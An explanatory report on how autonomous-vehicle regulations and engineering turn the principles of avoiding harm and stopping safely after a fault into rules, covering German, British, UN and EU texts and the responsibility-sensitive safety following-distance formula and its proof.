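# Basic safety principles for autonomous vehicles: avoiding harm and stopping safely after a fault

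## What a driverless vehicle does and why it needs principles

A driverless vehicle is a car, taxi, bus or lorry that drives itself on public roads with no human at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving. This usually includes cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), computers, and electronic links to the steering and brakes. Robotaxi companies already sell rides in such vehicles in the United States, China, Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

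Lawmakers and engineers try to keep driverless vehicles safe partly through long technical requirements and partly through a few broad principles, such as "avoid harming people" and "when a fault occurs, move safely to an approved stopping area". Any licensed driver would agree with both principles and work out the details while driving, such as how near to a cyclist is too near, or whether a bus stop is an acceptable place to stop when smoke is coming out of the bonnet. For a driverless vehicle, someone has to decide these details in advance.

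What a safety principle requires depends on who is supposed to follow it. If "avoid harming people" is an instruction to the driving software, the program must compute which movements could hurt someone. Designers can also treat it as their own duty, and fit a second braking circuit or refuse to offer rides in snow. A regulator can use it as a criterion for approving the vehicle. A vehicle can easily satisfy the principle in one of these senses but not another. For example, a careful company might build a very safe vehicle whose software contains no representation of harm. Actual rules combine these senses. China's mandatory standard, which takes effect in July 2027, requires the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human and separately requires the manufacturer to test it in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory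 national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The UN regulation of June 2026 requires manufacturers to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", as AFP reported.

### The driving task and who takes over

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. One reseller's catalogue now lists the 2021 edition as superseded by a September 2026 revision. The 2021 edition defines the "dynamic driving task" as the "real-time operational and tactical functions" that a vehicle needs in traffic. Steering and braking are operational, and changing lane or giving way is tactical. The definition excludes choosing the destination, which is strategic. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, adds in a post since updated to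 the 2021 edition that the task may not involve motion, so a vehicle waiting at a red light is still driving.

ISO/SAE's taxonomy (2021), the international version of the standard, makes explicit that avoiding crashes is part of the job for a system that performs the whole driving task. The principle of avoiding harm to people therefore falls within that task. The stopping principle belongs to a separate function, the fallback, which is what the system or a person does when the ADS fails or is about to leave the conditions it was built for. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, draws on J3016 to explain that a system able to perform one of these functions may be unable to perform the other, so a vehicle may drive well but be unable to stop safely after a fault.

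SAE sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5, and a key difference between them is who must take over. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and be ready to take full control instantly. Around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had such features, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency (IEA) outlook on electric cars. Only systems at Level 3 and above count as an ADS. At Level 3, the person may look away but must respond when the system alerts them. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale, gives ten seconds' warning. At its top speed of 95 km/h, the car covers about 260 metres in that time, so the system must keep driving competently while the person gets ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz dropped the feature from its latest model update in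 early 2026, and the IEA describes a wider shift away from Level 3, though interest is growing in China.

At Level 4 nobody in the vehicle has to take over. Level 5 would extend this to all the conditions in which humans can drive, but the IEA sees no such car in prospect. The difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters for the principle of stopping safely after a fault. Some Level 3 systems can pull onto a hard shoulder by themselves when there is one and it is free of obstacles. FAME explains that they remain at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee such a stop everywhere they operate. A human therefore has to stop the car safely where the software cannot, whereas from Level 4 upwards the machine has full responsibility for doing so.

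Operators of Level 4 vehicles still employ remote assistants, who support the vehicles from a control centre. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, published guidance on how to train these assistants (AVSC, 2026).

The technical name for "everywhere they operate" is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, area) for which the makers designed the system. Drive Pilot's ODD was dense traffic in good weather, at up to 95 km/h, on motorways in parts of Germany and the United States. A robotaxi's ODD is more like an area on a city map. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had over 1,200 vehicles on more than 860 square kilometres in San Francisco but only some 50 on 130 square kilometres in Houston, according to a Bloomberg breakdown cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*.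 The operator sets these borders and can change them quickly. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in late October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in five areas within a single week. The existing principles must then apply to the streets, junctions and stopping places in each new area.

### From sensing to braking

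A driverless vehicle performs the driving task as a chain of computations. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides the task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, and a woman walks out from behind a parked van.

Perception turns raw sensor readings into a list of objects. A neural network, working mainly on camera images, puts a box around the woman and estimates the probability that the box contains a pedestrian. The perception software does not weigh harm. The designers applied the principle "avoid harming people" months earlier, when they chose how high that probability must be before the vehicle reacts. If the threshold is too low, the vehicle brakes for shadows and the car behind may run into it, but if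 it is too high, the vehicle misses people.

The next step is situation interpretation, in which the software predicts what a pedestrian may do: stop, carry on or turn back. The vehicle keeps its speed if the software treats everyone at the kerb as likely to stay there, but passes every bus stop very slowly if it treats everyone as likely to step out. A wet road lengthens the braking distance, so the same prediction then requires a lower speed.

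A principle fits most naturally in planning. The planner compares possible paths and speeds and selects one, so a programmer can make it discard every path that passes too close to a person, or penalize such paths heavily. The planner would also apply the stopping principle, by replacing the passenger's destination with the nearest suitable place to stop. Control then converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure. Designers can add a safeguard at this stage too, such as a small separate program that brakes for an obstacle directly ahead, whatever path the planner has selected.

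The planner can protect only the people whom the perception system has detected, and no improvement to the planner can fix this weakness.

Some companies merge the stages. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. The more completely such a network connects camera images to steering, the fewer separate planning steps there are where designers could add a rule. They can no longer point to the line of code that contains a principle, but they can still choose the training examples or add a check on the network's output.

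### Faults and limitations

The second running principle begins "when a fault occurs", which does not cover every kind of failure. A fault is a breakdown, such as a failed camera, an overheated computer or a leaking brake line. A limitation is a situation in which every part works as its makers intended but the result is still wrong, because the software misclassifies what is in front of it. A monitoring program can detect a failed camera because the images stop arriving. The same check can miss a detector that labels a crouching child as a bag, because the detector still sends its answer on time and in the right format, possibly with high confidence.

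In J3016, the fallback follows either a system failure that affects driving performance or departure from the operational design domain (ODD). ISO/TS 14812 lists the same two triggers, according to FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025). Sudden fog can be a trigger without any fault if it takes the vehicle outside its ODD, so the principle of stopping safely after a fault, read literally, is narrower than the engineers' fallback. Neither covers a misread scene on an ordinary street in good weather. Only "avoid harming people" covers the child mistaken for a bag, and following that principle doesn't give the vehicle any sign that something is wrong.

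Wörmann and colleagues describe a study by Hasan and others that tested pedestrian detectors on collections of street images unlike those they had trained on. General-purpose object detectors given larger and more varied training data outperformed detectors built specifically for pedestrians. The suggested explanation was that the usual pedestrian collections contain too few people and too little variety for the specialised detectors to generalise well. People who were partly hidden or far away were also difficult to detect. These results are from 2022 or earlier and do not measure what a robotaxi can detect in 2026. The gap in the data is harder to overcome, because nobody can ethically collect many real recordings of a car about to hit someone. Developers use simulation to fill it. Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, says that a system it launched in November 2026 can generate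 up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day, according to The Straits Times. That figure does not show whether the simulated pedestrians are unusual in the same ways as real ones.

### One demand in three forms

A principle states an aim but not how to achieve it. A rule prescribes an action for a type of situation. A specification sets the quantities, so that two engineers looking at the same recording would agree on whether the vehicle complied. Here is one requirement about pedestrians in all three forms, with invented numbers.

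| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Principle | Avoid harming pedestrians. |
| Rule | Give way to anyone who is on a marked crossing or about to step onto it. |
| Specification | If a person is on a marked crossing, or within 1 metre of its kerb, when the vehicle is 40 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h or less, the vehicle stops at least 2 metres short of the crossing and waits until the person is clear of both. |

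The specification is the only one of the three that an engineer can test with a dummy and a tape measure, and the only one from which the engineer can calculate how quickly the vehicle must react. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a fairly gentle deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance is about 32 metres. The vehicle has 38 metres to use, so the remaining 6 metres leave it roughly 0.4 seconds to detect the person and begin braking.

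The specification's precision causes problems. A vehicle following it will wait indefinitely for someone who has stopped at the kerb to read a phone. The specification does not cover a man lying in the road fifty metres from any crossing, and neither does the rule, though the principle plainly does. The word "person" is also ambiguous. If it means anyone who is really there, a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian and runs her over has broken the specification, but if it means anyone the detector has reported, the same vehicle has complied. An engineer writing an onboard check will be drawn to the second meaning, because the software has access only to its own detections.

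### The scale of deployment

Gaps of this kind matter more now that driverless vehicles are no longer rare. The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, and the IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million for 2035. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, Waymo announced in March 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that by the end of October the company operated in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as "up next". Baidu (2026) says its Apollo Go service has a footprint of 30 cities, which appears to include test sites such as London, and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026. In the same release, Baidu claims an "outstanding safety record" but gives no crash figures to support it.

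Those numbers come from the companies themselves. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's regulator and reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in a million rides would occur about every three weeks, with one operator in one state. The cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so when something goes wrong, there is often nobody on board to describe it.

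The best reason for having principles behind the rules is that no list of rules will cover every one-in-a-million case. Anyone who relies on the principles still has to find out exactly what they require, which takes priority when two conflict, and how an outsider could tell whether the vehicle followed them.

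## The principles that regulators have written

Germany published 20 ethical rules for driverless vehicles in 2017 and passed a law in 2021. Britain published a draft of ten safety principles in June 2026, a week before a UN forum adopted the first global rules. The EU has had a regulation since 2022 and amended it in March 2026. All these texts contain some version of "avoid harming people", but they differ in who has to act on it and whether anyone can enforce it.

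| Text | Who has to act on it | Ranking | Legal force in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethical rules (2017) | Lawmakers, developers, driving schools | Human life above animals and property | None |
| German act (2021) | Manufacturers, vehicle keepers, remote supervisors | Human life first; traffic law above finishing the journey | Binding |
| British draft principles (2026) | The transport secretary, when authorising a vehicle | None | None until Parliament approves them |
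| UN rules (2026) | Manufacturers and approval authorities | One general standard plus detailed requirements | Regulation not yet in force |
| EU regulation (2022, amended 2026) | Manufacturers and approval authorities | One general standard plus detailed requirements | Binding |

### Germany's rules and its act

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated and connected driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its report of June 2017 set out 20 rules. Rule 2 puts the protection of people above any calculation of overall benefit, and allows the state to license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Under rule 7, when danger is unavoidable, the software must allow damage to animals or property if that will prevent injury to a person. Rule 19 contains the stopping principle,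 which is that in an emergency the vehicle must reach a "safe condition" without human help. The commission did not define this condition and called for a common definition.

The rules were non-binding expert advice for several audiences. A licensing authority could apply rule 2, rule 7 covers what programmers should build, and under rule 20 driving schools should teach people how to use automated systems.

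The German parliament then turned some of this advice into law. The act on autonomous driving, in force since 28 July 2021, amended the Road Traffic Act and allows Level 4 vehicles in operating areas that an authority has approved. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit only if the vehicle meets a list of technical requirements. The vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is inevitable. It must also recognise its own limits and bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, if it reaches one of those limits, comes to the edge of its operating area or suffers a technical fault that impairs autonomous driving.

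The act defines this condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on. This differs from requiring a stop in an approved area, which an official can inspect beforehand but a vehicle with failing brakes may be unable to reach. Under the German wording, the vehicle always has a place to head for, but its software must judge which place is safest.

The German act also requires a vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if it could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, next to a solid line that drivers may not cross. Many human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line anyway, but a vehicle under the act has to stop. It can then propose a manoeuvre to its "technical supervision", a person who can remotely clear it to carry on. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger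 someone, the vehicle must not carry it out.

### Britain's ten principles

Britain's Parliament settled the legal framework first and left the principles for later. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The draft appeared on 17 June 2026 in a consultation document, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). In shortened form, the draft expects self-driving vehicles to do the following:

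1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code (Britain's official guide to the rules of the road), including temporary restrictions such as diversions.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times, including during unexpected events.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards, acting in time "to avoid or minimise harm".
4. Adapt to road and weather conditions and maintain safe margins.
5. Behave in a way that other road users understand, and signal intentions clearly.
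6. Improve road safety for all, by seeking to minimise risk to occupants and others and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services, which includes responding to instructions from them and from other authorised officials.
9. Operate autonomously only within their design limits, recognise those limits, and have "appropriate strategies" for when they may exceed them.
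10. Suit the territory where they operate. Any comparison with human drivers must use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

Principles 3, 6 and 7 together cover avoiding harm to people, but their wording is less strict than "avoid harming people", since a vehicle that seeks to minimise harm may still cause some. The department considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions, partly because automated vehicles may introduce risks of their own in mixed traffic.

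Every principle is worded as a statement about the vehicle, but the legal duty falls on the transport secretary, who must have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test. The test requires that the vehicle's makers designed it to travel autonomously and that it can do so safely and legally. The secretary must also assess every year how far the authorised fleet's performance is consistent with the principles. According to the draft, the regulated company will in practice be responsible for making its vehicles comply. Having regard to the principles means giving them weight, so the secretary could in theory authorise a vehicle that is weak on one principle and strong on the others.

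The ten principles have no order of priority. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a driverless vehicle waiting at a red light. Rolling over the stop line might let the ambulance through, as principle 8 seems to favour, but it would break the traffic law in principle 1. An official reviewing the vehicle can weigh the two principles and accept either behaviour, but programmers have to choose one, and the draft has no guidance on which. The lack of a ranking is therefore a much smaller problem for the statement's official purpose than it would be for a company that tried to program the ten principles directly.

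The draft contains no principle about faults. Respondents to a call for evidence in summer 2025 had suggested three behaviours specific to automated vehicles: learning across the fleet, making transparent and risk-based decisions, and detecting and responding to faults within the vehicle. The department replied that it had developed principles for two such attributes, compliance with the limits of the authorisation and design for the local territory, but did not explain why it left out faults.

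Principle 9 comes closest to the stopping principle. The limits it refers to include "the capability of the automated driving system to perform the driving task", and a failed sensor reduces that capability. But its wording is about the conditions a vehicle was designed for, so it does not clearly cover a fault such as a leaking brake line, and it does not mention stopping. This omission may matter little in practice, because vehicles will also need type approval, a separate check against technical standards. The department intends to use the new UN regulation for that check, and that regulation has its own fallback requirements.

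### What "careful and competent" means

Under the 2024 act, the principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The department set the standard at "equivalent" to such drivers, the lowest level the act permits. The act also requires that roads become safer than they would be without automated vehicles, and the department expects that meeting the standard will achieve this. It reasons that the average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted, so a fleet that always matched a careful and competent driver would be safer than the average driver.

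In their 2022 report, the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in Britain, described three possible safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All their respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed beyond that, so the commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

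Nobody has yet defined "careful and competent driver" exactly. Participants in six public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, though they accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That standard is much more demanding than an ordinary licence, but "careful and competent" could describe drivers who meet either one.

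The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a second document with the same date and main title, summarises the 80 responses to the 2025 call for evidence. Some respondents wanted vehicles to beat the 1.6 seconds that, they said, courts regard as a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive and respond to a hazard. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 22 metres in that time. In the earlier example of a pedestrian crossing, the vehicle had 38 metres to stop. A driver who took the full 1.6 seconds would have 16 metres left for braking and would need to decelerate at about 6 metres per second squared, twice the gentle rate assumed in that example. Engineers can test reaction time, but it is only part of careful driving. A careful driver who saw someone waiting at the kerb would probably have slowed down already.

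The department chose to describe the standard through behaviours partly because respondents and workshop participants described good driving that way, with examples such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. Another reason was that British driving examiners and vehicle approval officials had already adapted the framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles. Officials can also test behaviour before a vehicle goes on sale, whereas collision statistics are available only afterwards, which is one reason the department declined to set a numerical target.

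The department considers that if a vehicle demonstrates careful and competent behaviours, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This inference is the weak point, because it holds only if the tested behaviours carry over to situations that nobody tested. Respondents in 2025 warned that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so "might be consistently wrong in certain scenarios". If a human driver misjudges one kind of junction, the danger is limited to that driver's journeys, but a fleet running the same software can repeat the mistake wherever that kind of junction occurs. A test of behaviours would not reveal the problem unless it included such a junction.

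### Objections and the next steps in Britain

Those respondents answered before a draft existed, so their objections concern the government's earlier outline. Several thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines that do not get tired. They argued that it meant accepting the current number of deaths, and that the public would expect far more from a machine. Others feared that a higher standard would delay the vehicles and raise developers' costs, or make the vehicles so cautious that other drivers would react badly. Some objected to the comparison with human drivers, arguing that neither case law nor driving tests set a fixed standard of careful driving.

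Critics also thought the approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe), without enough independent scrutiny. Many industry respondents, by contrast, wanted Britain to follow the UN rules and add nothing of its own.

The objection about vulnerable people seems to have influenced the draft most. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness, and principles 6 and 7 partly meet that request. Respondents had also questioned whether sensors would recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, or children, who are low to the ground. A principle about interacting safely with such people gives officials grounds to demand evidence that the sensors can detect them, though it does not improve detection itself. No disability group was among the 65 organisations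 that responded.

The government kept cyber resilience and explainability out of the draft, although around a quarter of respondents had disagreed with its approach to excluded principles. It argues that other parts of the regulatory framework deal with both better. The text was still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The department has promised to publish a summary of the responses and its reply, and Parliament must then approve the statement before it takes effect. The department expects the wider framework in the second half of 2027.

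### The UN rules and "unreasonable risk"

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted its rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two parallel texts because the forum administers two treaties. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

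The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it will enter into force on the day of its adoption, around 30 January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month. The Global Technical Regulation never binds a company directly. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains that each signatory should start a national process to incorporate all or part of the regulation, and that a country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason.

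Most of the duties concern the manufacturer's organisation. According to UN News, manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS, credible test environments, continuous monitoring after sale, and a device in each vehicle that records safety data. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, includes a summary by Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group. He said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. China's representative told an earlier session that China's own rules would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

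These duties rest on two general tests. The ADS must be free of unreasonable risk, and "as a general concept" it must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. "Unreasonable risk" is an engineering term, which ISO 26262, the international standard on electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, defines as a risk that people would judge unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. Some risk will remain even in a vehicle that passes this test, so a collision does not by itself show that the vehicle failed. A vehicle could also fail without ever having crashed, for instance if an engineer discovers that one software error could disable the brakes.

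An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, number 157, defined unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Under that definition, the two tests are the same. Separate tests are useful because some risks have no human equivalent. For example, a comparison with a single careful driver cannot account for the danger of a hacker taking control of a thousand vehicles at once. But someone must then judge what is reasonable without a human benchmark. Some respondents in Britain thought "unreasonable risk" was too vague to apply, and warned that it might conflict with the wording "acceptably safe" in the 2024 act.

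GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a separate guidance document that officials and manufacturers are working on to help authorities interpret the rules in the same way. Their work shows how hard "unreasonable risk" is to define. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal by SAE on which problems manufacturers must report after sale. Under it, a performance issue would constitute an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it presents one. This definition is circular, although it does tell the analyst to consider how often the problem occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. It sets no threshold for either.

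An approval authority will have to set the threshold for what is reasonable. Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also covered countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the British representative replied that it covered only the authority granting the approval. Many countries could therefore receive a vehicle that was approved on one country's judgement of what is reasonable.

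The drafters also had to decide whom the vehicle must avoid harming. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the organisation Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that the definition of "other road user" include animals. The draft already treated animals as something the vehicle must handle, listing their behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts replied that the definition was critical and asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a meeting in July. In 2017, the German commission had grouped animals with property.

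Proposals to amend the rules began before Regulation 185 could enter into force. GlobalAutoRegs lists one dated 1 October 2026 from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. The proposal would clarify that certain systems may begin switching off at a user's request only if they determine that the user is available to take over driving.

### The EU's regulation

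The EU has had binding rules since 2022, when the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation applies directly in every member state and uses the same test as the UN. Manufacturers must document that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Like Regulation 185, the EU regulation also requires them to set up a safety management system.

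The technical annexes of the 2022 text give more direct instructions. When the system detects a risk of collision, it must carry out an appropriate emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or steering away, to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. Engineers can start to work with this version of the "avoid harming people" principle, although "appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable" still need numerical definitions.

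The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mattered mainly for production. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), it entered into force on 24 March and lifted the limit on how many vehicles manufacturers can have approved for automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out and the car parks itself.

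### Sentences that could decide a manoeuvre

A sentence can determine what a vehicle does next if it links a situation the software can recognise to an action the vehicle can perform. The clearest example is the German requirement to stop when the vehicle could continue only by making an illegal manoeuvre, provided the software recognises the line as solid and the lorry as stationary. The EU's sentence about emergency manoeuvres nearly meets this condition, and British principle 8 would too if a company put it into its software, at least where a police officer signals the vehicle to pull over.

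The stopping principle is harder to apply. Suppose a vehicle's front camera fails on a fast road. It could stop at once in its lane, use a bus stop 100 metres ahead, or continue slowly to a lay-by two kilometres away. The German act rules out driving on to the passenger's destination. The phrase "the safest possible place" requires designers to compare the safety of these options, but it does not specify how to weigh two kilometres of driving with poorer vision against the danger of standing in a live lane. British principle 9 requires only an "appropriate" strategy. The UN rules call the end state of a fallback a mitigated risk condition. A proposed guidance text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or what the end state should be.

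"Unreasonable risk" and "improve road safety in Great Britain for all" cannot decide a manoeuvre in this way, because they concern accident rates across thousands of vehicles over years of driving, and a single use of the brakes has no such rate. An official can apply them to test results and fleet records, and can refuse or withdraw an approval. They therefore greatly influence which vehicles reach the road, and can affect every manoeuvre indirectly through the manufacturer's design work.

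Some sentences written for officials may still be useful for judging a single manoeuvre afterwards. The Department for Transport suggests that the behaviours in its draft could help the authorities decide whether a vehicle's driving in a particular collision met the standard, and whether to impose a sanction. An investigator with the recordings could then check whether the vehicle responded to the hazard in time, as expected under principle 3, but would still need a figure for "in time", which the draft does not give.

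## Avoiding harm as a safe distance and a duty to respond

To define "in time" as a number, we must first decide which dangers a vehicle must be ready for, because it cannot be ready for all of them. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway may have other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If the drivers on either side steer inwards, they will hit the car whatever its software does.

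Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this example to show that no manufacturer can guarantee zero accidents. They call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any later time, and the car in the middle lane has no such action. A rule against entering positions like this would keep the car parked, because they occur on every motorway with more than two lanes. City streets raise the same difficulty at lower speeds. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that traffic would be in permanent gridlock if vehicles treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out.

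A moving vehicle therefore cannot satisfy "avoid harming people" if the principle covers every harm that could occur. The principle should cover only the harms that a vehicle can reasonably prevent, which means deciding how much bad driving to expect from others. Human drivers make such assumptions all the time, for example that an oncoming lorry will stay on its side of the road. Under the duty of care in negligence law, people must take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others, and courts settle what is reasonable case by case.

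Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, developed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the best-known attempt to express this duty mathematically.

### Five common-sense rules

RSS starts from five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

1. Keep far enough back never to run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not force your way into a gap that is too small.
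3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Under the third rule, a vehicle with a green light must still avoid hitting a car stuck in the middle of the junction.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a version of these rules that matches how people understand the law, allows a vehicle to make progress in traffic, and lets engineers prove that the vehicle complies. A set of rules can easily meet the first and third aims but fail the second. For example, a vehicle that changes lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody behind has to slow down would never change lanes in heavy traffic.

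The five rules are too informal for mathematical proof. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that engineers have to write a separate mathematical rule for each type of situation, such as following a car or crossing a junction. Each rule combines a condition that the vehicle can check from current positions and speeds with a "proper response", the driving that keeps it safe from then on. The condition allows for the worst behaviour that the rule's assumptions permit, so the vehicle doesn't need to predict exactly what will happen.

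### The safe following distance

In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane and the driver in front suddenly brakes hard. The safe distance is the gap the rear car needs to stop without a collision.

In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating when the front car starts to brake, and it continues to accelerate for its whole response time, ρ. In that time it covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes, and its braking distance, calculated as in the earlier pedestrian-crossing example, adds (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). Meanwhile the front car travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The rear car can use that stretch of road too, so the formula subtracts it:

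d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the safe distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car | To be calculated |
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s (72 km/h) each |
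| ρ | Longest time the rear car takes to start braking | 1 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Least deceleration that the rear car commits to afterwards | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking that the rear car must expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

With b_min at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 40.3 metres and the safe distance to 36.3 metres. Drivers who follow the common two-second rule would leave 40 metres at this speed.

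A company can therefore shorten the gap by 20 metres just by promising to brake harder. What it may promise depends on the meaning of b_min, which differs between papers. Hasuo treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while Koopman and colleagues treat it as the least braking the car is capable of. On a dry road, a car with good brakes can brake much harder than its passengers would like, so the second reading gives a shorter gap and a rougher ride in an emergency.

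The response time matters nearly as much. With b_min at 4 m/s², a driver who needed the 1.6 seconds mentioned in the British consultation would have to stay about 77 metres back. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to vehicles that run part of their computing on remote machines. Any network delay would lengthen ρ, and in the example each extra tenth of a second adds about 3.3 metres to the gap.

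### The proper response and the proof

A vehicle that keeps a safe distance can still lose it when the car ahead brakes. Under RSS, a situation is "dangerous" as soon as the gap is smaller than d, which may be well before a crash is likely. The rear car must then give the "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than a, and after that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must not move off. The front car must never brake harder than b_max.

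The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts with a single episode of braking. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, because b_min is less than b_max. So if the two cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the beginning or the end of the episode, and the formula keeps it above zero at both.

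This result extends to a whole journey by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. Before any collision, the gap must shrink below d, and at that moment the rear car begins the proper response. The response prevents a collision and ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, in which case it waits until the gap is safe. The car then has a safe gap, as it did at the start, so the same reasoning applies each time the gap shrinks below d.

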